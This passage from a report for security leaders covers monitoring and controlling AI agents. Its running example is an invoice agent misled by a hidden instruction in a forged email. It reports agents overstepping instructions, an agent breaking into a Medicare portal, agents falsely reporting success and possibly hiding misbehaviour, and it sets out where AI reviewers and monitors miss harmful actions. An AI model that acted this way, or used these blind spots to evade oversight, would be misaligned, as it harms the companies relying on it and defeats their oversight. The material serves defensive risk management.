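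If the agent writes a plan before it starts, software can compare the plan with its actions. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a platform that lists the tools an agent used without planning to and those it planned to use but didn't. The invoice agent's plan would include looking up the order, paying and sending an email. When the hidden line leads it to edit the supplier's bank details, the platform lists the edit as unplanned. The comparison covers only which tools the agent used, so it would not reveal a payment to the wrong account. It also fails if the agent reads the forged email before planning and includes the edit in its plan. Toruk gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the comparison.

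A second AI model can review each action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, does this in auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which might persuade it, or the documents the agent read, which might contain hidden instructions. A similar reviewer for the invoice agent would see that the clerk had asked the agent to pay invoices and that the agent was now trying to change a supplier's bank details. It could block the change without seeing the forged email, but it could not tell where the new account number came from.

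Finally, the company can require a person's approval for risky actions. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for financial firms that sends an action to a person if it is irreversible, has a high impact or rests on uncertain evidence. In the paper's example, an agent examines an email that appears to impersonate a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent is 71% confident that the email is fake, so it recommends holding the payment and refers the case to a person. The system has not been tested in production.

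### How often AI reviewers are right

The two measures of a reviewer's performance are its miss rate (the share of harmful actions it lets through) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it flags). Either rate is easy to lower if the other is ignored. For example, a reviewer that flags every action has a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 22 AI models judge 3,010 written samples, half of which contained misbehaviour such as insecure code or cheating on a test. Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff's agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test of auto mode, which produced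 253 actions from 128 scenarios such as cancelling a job or restarting a service.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers a narrower problem, agents that report success after failing. For example, the invoice agent might report that a payment went through when the bank had rejected it. The paper compares a small program trained to spot such cases with general AI models acting as judges, and lets each flag 10% of an agent's runs. The table's false-alarm rates for this test are calculated from other figures in the paper.

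| Test | Reviewer | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 22 AI models | Under 10% to about 70% | Varied widely |
| Anthropic, real cases | Auto mode | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, invented data leaks | Auto mode | 5.7% | 0.4% (same ordinary calls) |
| BestHub | Auto mode | 81% | 19.8% |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Trained program | 28% | About 5% |
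| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Best AI judge | 87% | About 10% |

The results of the two tests of auto mode differ by far more than chance can explain. Anthropic's 17% is based on only 52 cases, but the true figure for cases like them is probably between 9% and 30%. The two tests used different kinds of cases. Anthropic's came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so a person had already recognised the problem. The stress test varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage an action could do. It used another AI model, with some human checking, to label actions as harmful, and those labels may be debatable. Neither test involved payments, so a CISO cannot use either figure for the invoice agent.

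Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A reviewer of the invoice agent could make the same mistake by treating "pay this supplier" as permission to update the supplier's bank details.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more harmful behaviour. Auto mode first applies a quick filter that flags 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 1.8% of the invented leaks. A slower review of the flagged calls cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 5.7%. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off across their 22 models. When they told the models to quote evidence for each accusation, the models missed fewer open violations of safety rules but flagged many more harmless samples.

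Good results on one kind of harm may not carry over to another. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero. But the trained model missed 86% of the cases in which a program satisfied its test without doing the job. Even after training on every kind of misbehaviour in their collection, the model missed 70% of unfamiliar cheating of this sort, compared with 49% before any training. They mostly tested cheaper models, some of which are now old, so today's best models may do better.

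### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a large company's agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of which are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which is better on both counts than auto mode's results on real cases. It would catch nine harmful calls a day and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven analysts.

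The general formula is:

share of alerts that are true = (harmful calls × detection rate) ÷ (harmful calls × detection rate + harmless calls × false-alarm rate)

People tend to judge such a detector by its 90% figure and forget how rare harmful calls are. This is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the idea to software that detects break-ins, and concluded that false alarms limit its usefulness more than missed attacks do. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considered a small office network with two attempted break-ins a day. For two-thirds of its alerts to be true, software that caught every attempt could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000.

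The table shows what different improvements would do for the company with a million tool calls.

| Change | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catch every harmful call | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Judge whole tasks | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Check only risky actions | 9 | 20 | 31% |

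The fourth row assumes that the calls belong to 50,000 tasks of 20 calls each, with the ten harmful calls in different tasks. It also assumes that the detector judges each task once, with the same error rates as before. OpenAI uses this type of monitor for agents that work for long periods. It reviews everything the agent has done so far on a task and can pause the work while the user checks it.

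Grouping the existing alerts by task would help much less. If the 1,000 false alerts occur at random, they fall in about 990 different tasks, so analysts still have almost as many cases to open. Grouping helps when many alerts come from the same task, for instance when one unusual but harmless task sets off 30.

For the last row, suppose that the detector reviews only the 20,000 of the million calls that are payments, changes to bank details or messages to outsiders, and that all ten harmful calls are among them. Auto mode takes roughly this approach, letting agents read files and edit those in the current project without review and using the reviewing model only for actions that could do more damage. The benefit of reviewing fewer calls depends on identifying the risky ones correctly. If two of the ten harmful calls are of a kind that the company considers safe, the detector never examines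 them, and its overall detection rate drops from 90% to 72%.

Even 31% may be too low for the people who read the alerts to keep trusting them. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. For half the alerts in the last row to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 2,200.

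A false alarm is also less disruptive if no person has to deal with it. When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. At a million calls a day, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would mean 4,000 extra attempts by agents instead of 4,000 useless alerts for analysts. OpenAI also runs several automatic checks before its staff get involved. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), its internal monitoring includes probes that read a model's internal activations, an AI reviewer and an agent that investigates. A company that uses another company's model over the internet can copy the reviewer and the investigator, but it normally cannot read the model's activations.

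### What people catch when they approve actions

A person who approves actions in advance can prevent harm that can't be undone, such as a payment to a fraudster who empties the account within the hour, but only if the person pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests, and suggests that many click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because if ten requests in a million were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.999% of them.

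Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

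The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a clerk handling the company's money, because they worked in a test environment on somebody else's project. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less, and it reports no false-alarm rate for the experiment. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers did worse as the session went on, since the stakes stayed the same. A similar decline could affect a clerk who approves 95 payments a day and reaches the fiftieth soon after lunch.

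Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved each action, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable because users chose their own mode, and some may have used manual approval for their riskiest work.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks and 3% of requests for single actions, though part of the difference may be that a plan gives people more to disagree with. A company would probably still do better to ask its clerks for a few important approvals than for 2,000 routine ones. If 15 suppliers a month change their bank details, a clerk could phone each one on the number already on file. The call would give the clerk information that neither the invoice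 agent nor an AI reviewer has, which makes this approval much more valuable than a second look at the same email.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But in August it made auto mode the default for individual and small-team customers. In October it said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps and email administrators before larger organisations switch. A CISO who lists human approval as a control on these agents should check which mode staff are using.

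### What a quiet month proves

Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no harm. By the rule of thumb used for the 300 test invoices (three divided by the number of trials), the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful tasks is no higher than 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 in a million.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful task they see. If they recognise only half, 3,000 reviews are equivalent to 1,500 perfect ones, and the rate of harmful tasks could be as high as 0.2%, or 2,000 in a million. To show with the same confidence that no more than ten tasks in a million are harmful, perfect reviewers would have to check 300,000 tasks and find no harmful ones, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. It makes more sense to review every change of bank details and a small random sample of everything else, in case harm turns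 up where nobody expected it.

The cases also have to differ from one another. Anthropic hired a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to attack its newest models with hidden instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. Dividing three by 720 gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeating a scenario adds much less information than testing a new one. Counting only the scenarios gives a limit of about 4%, and even that applies only to attacks like these.

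The zero is also weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because on average only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The effect of an AI reviewer is clearer in the same evaluation's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19% of attacks succeeded with no reviewer and 5.8% with the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

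A lack of alerts from a detector is weaker evidence of safety than a random sample in which reviewers find no harm, because the detector may be unable to recognise the harm. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of coding-agent runs in the five months to March. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read carefully. Yet in June an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, and the company took 54 days to find out. Months without a highest-severity alert from one group of agents did not show that OpenAI would notice serious harm by another group.

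*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) observes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence because they are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. If they get better at it, a log that shows no misbehaviour will be even weaker evidence that none occurred.

### Planting harmless test events

A security team can measure how well it detects harmful behaviour by planting events that look harmful but aren't. For the invoice agent, the team could create a test supplier and email a forged invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay £1 into an account the company owns. Only two or three people should know about the test. They record whether the agent followed the instruction, whether anything raised an alert, whether the analyst on duty took the alert seriously, and how long each step took.

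If the agent ignores the hidden line, the test has only shown how the agent behaves. To test the detector, the team should also make the harmful change directly, by editing the test supplier's bank details with a test copy of the agent's credential, and check whether the detector flags the change.

If the team plants 40 such events over a quarter and detects 36, its detection rate for events like these is 90%, with a 95% range of roughly 77% to 96%. The team can use this rate to estimate how many real incidents occurred, including those it missed. If it also caught nine real frauds of the same kind, there were probably about ten. If it had detected only 20 of the 40 planted events, nine frauds would suggest about 18. The team needs to record the planted events separately so that they don't inflate the company's count of incidents.

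These tests are limited because a team tends to plant the kinds of harm it already looks for. The detector in Yang and colleagues' experiment would have scored 100% on planted insecure code while missing most of the cheating. One remedy is to keep some tests secret from the people who build the detector. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved auto mode, Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

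A company can also test its safeguards by replaying its own past incidents. OpenAI did this with a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, and reports that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only ones of low severity. This test is a sensible minimum, but any safeguard should do well on the incidents that prompted it. Monitoring also needs outside testing, which has found new weaknesses at two companies. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR in October, reported some at OpenAI, and METR (2026) reported others after a similar exercise at Anthropic.

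### From an alert to a stopped agent

After an alert that the invoice agent has changed the paper supplier's bank details and is about to pay, the system should first hold that payment automatically. Holding one payment for an hour does little harm if the alert is false. Shutting down the whole agent after every alert would be far more disruptive, because many alerts are false. Auto mode blocks single actions at first, then hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing harmless work would reach 20 blocks only after about 5,000 calls on average.

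An analyst then opens the trace, finds that the new account number came from an email, and phones the supplier. If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, the analyst stops the agent. Toruk's platform has buttons to stop, pause, resume or revoke a running agent, but the agent has to check in to collect the command. Toruk acknowledges that it cannot control an agent that cannot reach the platform. The company should therefore also cancel the agent's credentials and any tokens already issued, which works even if the agent never collects the command. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping models across the company's research computers. If the system fails, it stops the models' output instead of letting them run unsupervised.

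Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than detecting the problem or carrying out the stop. In one OpenAI incident that Rein cites, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that makes a tool call every two seconds would make 4,500 calls in that time. OpenAI's Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision, which is enough time for about 17 calls. The OpenAI incident was still much shorter than the 15 hours that Trellix's respondents reported for detecting and responding to an insider incident. A company can shorten the delay by deciding in advance who may stop the invoice agent at night, and by promising not to punish anyone who stops it over a false alarm.

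Once the agent has stopped, the team can start reversing what it did. The team restores the supplier's old bank details and asks the bank to recall any payment to the new account, which may fail if the money has already left that account. It also lists everything else the agent did on the same task and searches the mailbox for similar emails about other suppliers' accounts. If the agent emailed the supplier list to a stranger, the company has to warn the suppliers.

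Before restarting the agent, the team also needs to delete any note about the new account from the agent's memory. The team can then run the forged email through a test copy of the agent to check that the new safeguards stop the payment, and issue fresh credentials.

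## What do security leaders decide and report when part of the risk stays unseen?

After the forged invoice, the company could restart its agent as before, restart it with tighter limits or go back to paying bills by hand. CISOs face similar choices with agents they know much less about, and they must explain their choices to a board and sometimes to a regulator or insurer.

### What CISOs say they are doing

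*CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) reports that more than 30 CISOs met weekly earlier that year to work out how companies can adopt agents safely. They met through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a members-only group for security executives. CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026) is the public summary of their work. Only subscribers get the detailed templates, including one for a kill switch and one for assessing vendors.

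The CISOs set out a 90-day plan. In the first 30 days, a company forms a governance team, lists its current uses of AI, sorts them by risk and picks candidates for pilot projects. In the next 30 days, it sets rules for logging, identity and access, and starts the pilots. In the last 30 days, it approves the first agents for real work, connects their monitoring to the security team's alert desk and rehearses its response to an incident.

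This order suits a company that has yet to adopt agents. Most of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token had already found agents they hadn't known about. These would keep running for a month or two before the new rules took effect, and the public plan doesn't cover what to do about them in the meantime.

CSO Online's *CISOs tackle the AI visibility gap* (2026) describes how Dale Hoak, CISO of the software firm RegScale, spent about six months adapting old monitoring tools and buying new ones. He thinks he has now covered the gaps but is still "always a little wary". In the same article, Aaron Momin, CISO of the consultancy Synechron, estimates that traditional tools, such as web filters, might provide 80% or 90% of what a CISO needs, and that the rest requires additional products. If that estimate applied to counting agents, traditional tools would miss between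 18 and 36 agents at a company with 180.

Nick Kakolowski of IANS Research says many CISOs have to guess how much risk their company is willing to take, so they can't tell which blind spots matter. A board could help by setting a limit, such as £50,000, on how much any single agent can lose before somebody stops it.

### Restrict agents until they are visible, or allow them within limits?

Security leaders disagree mainly about agents that nobody has reviewed. An article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, argues that security starts with knowing every agent, including its identity, its access and the decisions it may make. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly advise companies to refuse any agent that is not in their registry.

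Tal Hornstein, the CISO of the payroll and production services company Cast & Crew, told CSO Online that security tools can't yet provide full visibility and that CISOs shouldn't let this slow adoption. He wants guardrails instead of barriers. A healthcare company's CISO told Deloitte that trying to prevent every compromise would make it very hard to get business done. Noam Vander, the CISO of the IT management software company Atera, argues for "better-defined autonomy, not less autonomy overall" in *AI agents need tighter access controls, say leaders* (Tarre, 2026).

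Vander wants somebody to decide in advance what each agent may access, which actions need approval and where its activity is logged, though he doesn't think people should approve every action. Nobody can make those decisions for an agent they don't know exists. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) also describes security leaders struggling with agents that have too much access, which is a problem even when the agents are known.

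The best argument for restricting agents first is that unreviewed ones can have far more access than anyone intended. An article in GeekWire describes a CISO who found an agent that could read and change the company's financial reporting system and customer database, and use its external communications platform. An agent like that could cause a serious loss before the security team reviewed it.

The best argument against blocking agents until a company can see all of them is that the block might never end. Hoak needed six months to get a view he was fairly happy with, and Jared Oluoch, a professor of information security at Eastern Michigan University, told CSO Online that full visibility may not be possible at present. In the meantime, the company gives up the agents' benefits, and some staff will move their agents somewhere harder to find.

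The better choice depends on which system the agent would access. If a limit on the bank account caps the loss from any agent, the company can let a new one start work before the review is finished. Losses from leaked customer data have no similar cap, so it makes sense to refuse unreviewed agents access to that data. Bansal (2026), in *AI Governance Programs*, suggests the simpler rule of governing the payroll agent and leaving the meeting summariser alone. That works for most meetings, but a summariser used in takeover talks holds some of the company's most valuable secrets.

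Security leaders have not settled who should approve which agent actions. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Through the CISO Lens* (2026) summarises three meetings in May and June that drew hundreds of participants. Participants broadly agreed that companies need an inventory of agents and that people should review some high-consequence actions, but they did not agree on which ones, or on how to hold anyone accountable when an agent causes harm.

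### Widening autonomy in stages

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners take a middle position. They advise companies to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to increase an agent's access and independence in steps, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. The agencies want people to make those decisions, so that an agent approved for low-risk work doesn't move on to riskier work by itself.

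For the invoice agent, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match invoices to orders and draft payments, which a clerk then makes | 3,000 drafts in a row without a wrong amount or account |
| 2 | Pay up to £500 to accounts already on file | Three months in which the payment system refuses every forged test invoice |
| 3 | Pay up to £10,000 to accounts already on file | None; the company reviews the agent every quarter |

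At 2,000 invoices a month, the first stage would take at least six weeks. By the earlier rule of thumb, 3,000 invoices without an error would show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 0.1%. If the vendor replaces the model, the agent should return to the first stage. A clerk would handle changes to bank details at every stage.

Six government agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If the company strictly followed that advice, the invoice agent could never leave the first stage. A company may reasonably decide to go further, but its board should know that doing so departs from the agencies' advice.

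### Five treatments for three kinds of agent

A CISO can refuse an agent, restrict it, demand its logs by contract, insure against the loss or accept the risk. How well each option works depends on what the company can see.

| Treatment | Invoice agent with full records | Supplier's agent without logs | Unknown agents on staff computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Possible, but costs clerks' time | Possible, but hard to check | Only at the systems they try to reach |
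| Restrict | Best value | Works on the company's own systems | The main defence |
| Demand logs | Needed only from the model provider | Worth asking for | Nobody to ask |
| Insure | Useful if the policy covers agents | May exclude a supplier's mistakes | Risky if the application overstates the company's controls |
| Accept | Reasonable for the remainder | Reasonable for a small, capped loss | Only for a limited time |

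### The invoice agent with full records

The company can compare the options in money because it knows what this agent does. Suppose a clerk costs £20 an hour and needs five minutes to pay an invoice. Paying 24,000 invoices a year by hand would take 2,000 hours and cost £40,000. The other figures below use the earlier estimates that a £400,000 fraud has a 20% chance of happening each year, or 5% if the agent may pay only accounts on file.

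| Option | Yearly cost | Expected loss to the company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the agent without limits | None | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| Refuse the agent | £40,000 | Losses when fraudsters fool clerks | More than £40,000 |
| Restrict it to accounts on file | £15,000 | £20,000 | £35,000 |
| Restrict it and insure losses above £100,000 | £15,000 plus the premium | £5,000 | £20,000 plus the premium |

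Restricting the agent is only slightly cheaper than refusing it. If the rule cut the likelihood to 7% instead of 5%, the total would be £43,000 and refusing might be cheaper, depending on how often fraudsters fool clerks. Full records won't quickly show which option is cheaper, because frauds this large are too rare to estimate how often they happen. But the company can use the records to check that the rule is working and, if it isn't, promptly find out why.

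Some approvals cost very little. Senior Executive's *AI Agents* quotes advice to require extra approval for moving money, exporting data and making administrative changes. If 15 suppliers a month change their bank details and a clerk spends ten minutes phoning each one to confirm the change, the calls take 30 hours a year and cost £600.

Refusing also gets harder over time. The manual work takes roughly one full-time clerk, and once the company has given that clerk other duties, it can't easily go back. Participants at the Cloud Security Alliance's New York meeting discussed exercises in which a company disconnects from its AI provider to see whether it can still operate. For the invoice agent, the company could pay suppliers by hand for a week.

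### A supplier's agent whose logs the company cannot get

A company could ban agents in its contract with its bookkeeping firm, but it would have trouble checking whether the firm complied if the firm ran an agent through its own staff's login.

A contract that allows agents and requires evidence is more practical. It might include these terms.

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| Disclose each agent and use a separate login for it | Lets the company distinguish agents from staff |
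| Keep full records for 90 days and supply them within two working days | Covers suppliers who complain after six weeks |
| Report incidents within 24 hours of discovering them | Leaves time to stop payments and meet legal deadlines |
| Give notice before changing the model | Lets the company repeat its tests |
| Stop the agent on request, at any hour | Limits the loss |

Participants in the Cloud Security Alliance's meetings thought that suppliers' self-assessments and online "trust centres" were designed mainly for the seller, and that periodic audits and contractual promises could not provide continuous assurance. They also discussed new contract terms, including notice of model changes and agreements that an AI provider will retain no data. Retaining no data protects confidentiality, but it leaves the provider with no logs of the text to share. A company that wants both confidentiality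 and logs has to keep its own copy.

The bookkeeping firm may refuse, since a small customer has little leverage over a large supplier. If it agrees, a signed promise is still worth testing by requesting the records of one ordinary payment. Logs do little to prevent fraud, but they help the company notice it sooner and explain it afterwards.

The company can limit payments from its own bank account without the firm's cooperation. With a £20,000 daily cap and three days to notice a problem, the most the agent could lose is £80,000. If the contract caps the firm's liability at its yearly fee of £30,000, the company or its insurer would bear at least £50,000. A finance director can decide whether to accept that loss. Without the payment cap, the same contract would leave the company bearing £370,000 of a £400,000 fraud.

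Logs matter more if the bookkeeping firm's agent handles staff salaries or medical claims, because a daily cap doesn't limit the harm from a leak. If the firm won't provide logs for that work, the company should keep the agent away from the data or find another firm.

### Unknown agents on employees' computers

A company protects itself from agents it doesn't know about mainly by limiting what they can reach. Administrators can require approval before staff give outside services access to their mailboxes, allow only company-managed computers to open sensitive systems, and set payment limits at the bank. These measures also block legitimate tools, so the company needs a quick way to approve them. The CISOs in the CyberRisk Collaborative similarly recommend giving business teams a clear way to experiment safely instead of vague restrictions.

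A company can't properly accept a risk that nobody has described, but it can accept a limited version of that risk for a short time. The decision needs an end date because temporary exceptions tend to become permanent without one. For example, the chief executive might agree to tolerate unlisted agents for 60 days while the security team searches for them, provided that none can reach payroll or customer records. After 60 days, the company either extends the decision or enforces a ban.

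### What insurers exclude

Insurance is less dependable than it looks, because some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These policies mainly cover claims by other people for injury, property damage or harm such as defamation, so they would seldom have paid for invoice fraud anyway. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. It is designed for policies that cover directors and officers, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits.

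Other insurers have moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording to confirm that its policies cover both security failures caused by AI and fraudulent payment instructions that use faked voices or video. Because insurers differ, a CISO has to read the company's own insurance policies to know what they cover.

Older policy wording that doesn't mention AI can also leave losses uncovered. Crime policies often pay when a fraudster deceives an *employee* into sending money, and an insurer could argue that an AI agent is not an employee. Cover for this kind of fraud often has a separate limit far below the policy's main one. The company should ask the insurer in writing whether it would pay if a forged email led the invoice agent to send money.

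Whether the policy is worth buying depends partly on whether the insurer would pay. With the restriction in place, insurance reduces the company's expected loss from £20,000 to £5,000, a saving of £15,000 a year. If there is only an even chance that the insurer would pay, the expected saving falls to £7,500, which is less than a £10,000 premium. The company might still buy the policy if a £400,000 loss would ruin it.

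Overstating a company's controls can also void its insurance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, because the company had declared that it used multi-factor authentication more widely than it did. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that tells its insurer it has a complete inventory of its AI agents could face the same dispute if an unlisted agent causes a loss.

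### What an honest board report contains

The CISOs in the CyberRisk Collaborative suggest nine topics for reports to the board, including high-risk uses, third-party AI, incident trends, policy exceptions and business value. One of their eight questions for executives is how the company knows that its agents are behaving as intended. But none of the nine topics is devoted to what the company doesn't know, and incident trends can look reassuring simply because nobody noticed the incidents.

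For the company with the invoice agent, one page of a quarterly report might look like this.

| Measure | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimated agents in the inventory | 150 of about 180 (83%) | Agents that both searches tend to miss, so the true share is probably lower |
| Share of actions traceable to a person | 312 of 400 sampled actions (78%, range 74–82%) | Actions on suppliers' systems |
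| Tested detection rate | 36 of 40 planted events (90%, range 77–96%) | Kinds of harm the team did not think to plant |
| Time to stop an agent | Median 22 minutes in six drills; longest 3 hours 10 minutes, at night | Agents whose credentials the company does not control |
| Largest possible loss through the main bank account | £20,000 a day, or £40,000 across midnight | Company credit cards, contracts and leaked data |
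| Unknown | What the bookkeeping firm's agent does; how many agents run on home computers; how much data unlisted agents have copied | |

Security leaders should read the measures together because the 90% detection rate applies only to agents that the company monitors. If unlisted agents go unmonitored and are as likely to cause harm as listed ones, the company would detect only about 75% of harmful events (0.83 × 0.90).

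Even when a company reports honestly, the share of agents in its inventory can fall as it finds more of them. If a third search finds 15 more agents but raises the estimated total from 180 to 220, the share falls from 83% to 75%. The CISO should explain this to the board in advance, because a team that expects criticism for a lower percentage has a reason not to search.

Gartner's *FAQs Evolving Insights on AI Risk and Governance for CISOs* recommends measures that show outcomes and allow comparison with other companies. The time needed to stop an agent fits that recommendation well, but incident counts and confidence do not. Bansal reports that 74% of organisations believed they could pass an AI compliance audit, while 84% of respondents to the Strata survey doubted they could pass one on agents. Bansal is an executive at Schellman, which sells audits. His article treats the gap between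 the 74% and the 27% with fully mature governance as a measure of risk, but a company might pass an audit without a fully mature programme.

His test for whether governance goes beyond paperwork is more useful. Under it, a company should be able to name a time when its programme changed a decision, cancelled a feature, forced a model to be retrained or made someone wait. A quarterly board report could include one such case, for example the month when the security team kept the invoice agent at the £500 limit because the agent had failed a test.

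The CISO should also use the report to ask the board for decisions. Constellation Research's *The Unsung Heroes of the AI Paradigm Shift* argues that a CISO should have a defined right to pause agents when risk passes an agreed threshold, within limits that the chief executive and board set beforehand. Cancelling an agent permanently would usually remain a wider executive decision. This division makes sense because a pause is easy to reverse and a fraudulent payment often isn't. The board in this example could approve the right to pause and choose between paying for night cover and accepting a possible three-hour delay.

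### Legal duties and their dates

Three sets of rules affect what a company must record or report, although none was written specifically for AI agents.

| Rules | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Keep automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products |
| EU NIS2 directive | Managers approve and oversee security measures; the company reports significant incidents | EU countries had to pass national laws by 17 October 2024 |
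| US securities rules | Listed companies disclose material cyber incidents | From 18 December 2023; 15 June 2024 for smaller companies |

The AI Act's logging rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates. Once the rules apply, providers will have to build high-risk systems that record events automatically. Providers and the companies using the systems will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

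The invoice agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because paying suppliers is not among the listed uses, but an agent that screens job applicants would be. A company that deletes such a screening agent's logs after 90 days would have to change that practice by December 2027. Companies that use AI, including either of these agents, must already take measures to help their staff understand it.

**NIS2** covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. Their management bodies must approve and oversee security measures and take training, and countries must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for breaches of the rules. The measures include asset management and supply chain security, so a regulator could reasonably ask about the inventory of agents and the bookkeeping firm. After a significant incident, the company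 must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Many countries were slow to pass the necessary laws, and in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them.

When American listed companies discover a cyber incident, they must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If it is, they must disclose it within four business days of that decision. The rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so an incident involving a supplier's agent may have to be disclosed. Companies must also describe in their annual reports how the board and management oversee cyber risk. In May 2025, five banking associations asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to withdraw the four-day rule.

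The reporting deadlines in NIS2 and the American rule begin only after the company knows about the incident. Neither these deadlines nor the one Australia is considering would have led OpenAI to discover the Medicare break-in sooner. The rules therefore put more time pressure on companies that detect incidents than on those that miss them. NIS2 partly makes up for this by also requiring security measures.

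### Personal liability after SolarWinds

Forrester's *CISOs Have Plenty Of Work To Do In An AI-Driven Future* predicts that many companies will hold the CISO accountable when agents cause harm, which would make such harm a personal risk for the CISO. The best-known test of a CISO's legal liability followed a cyberattack that did not involve AI agents. In 2020, SolarWinds, which sells network management software, learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates that up to 18,000 customers had installed. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

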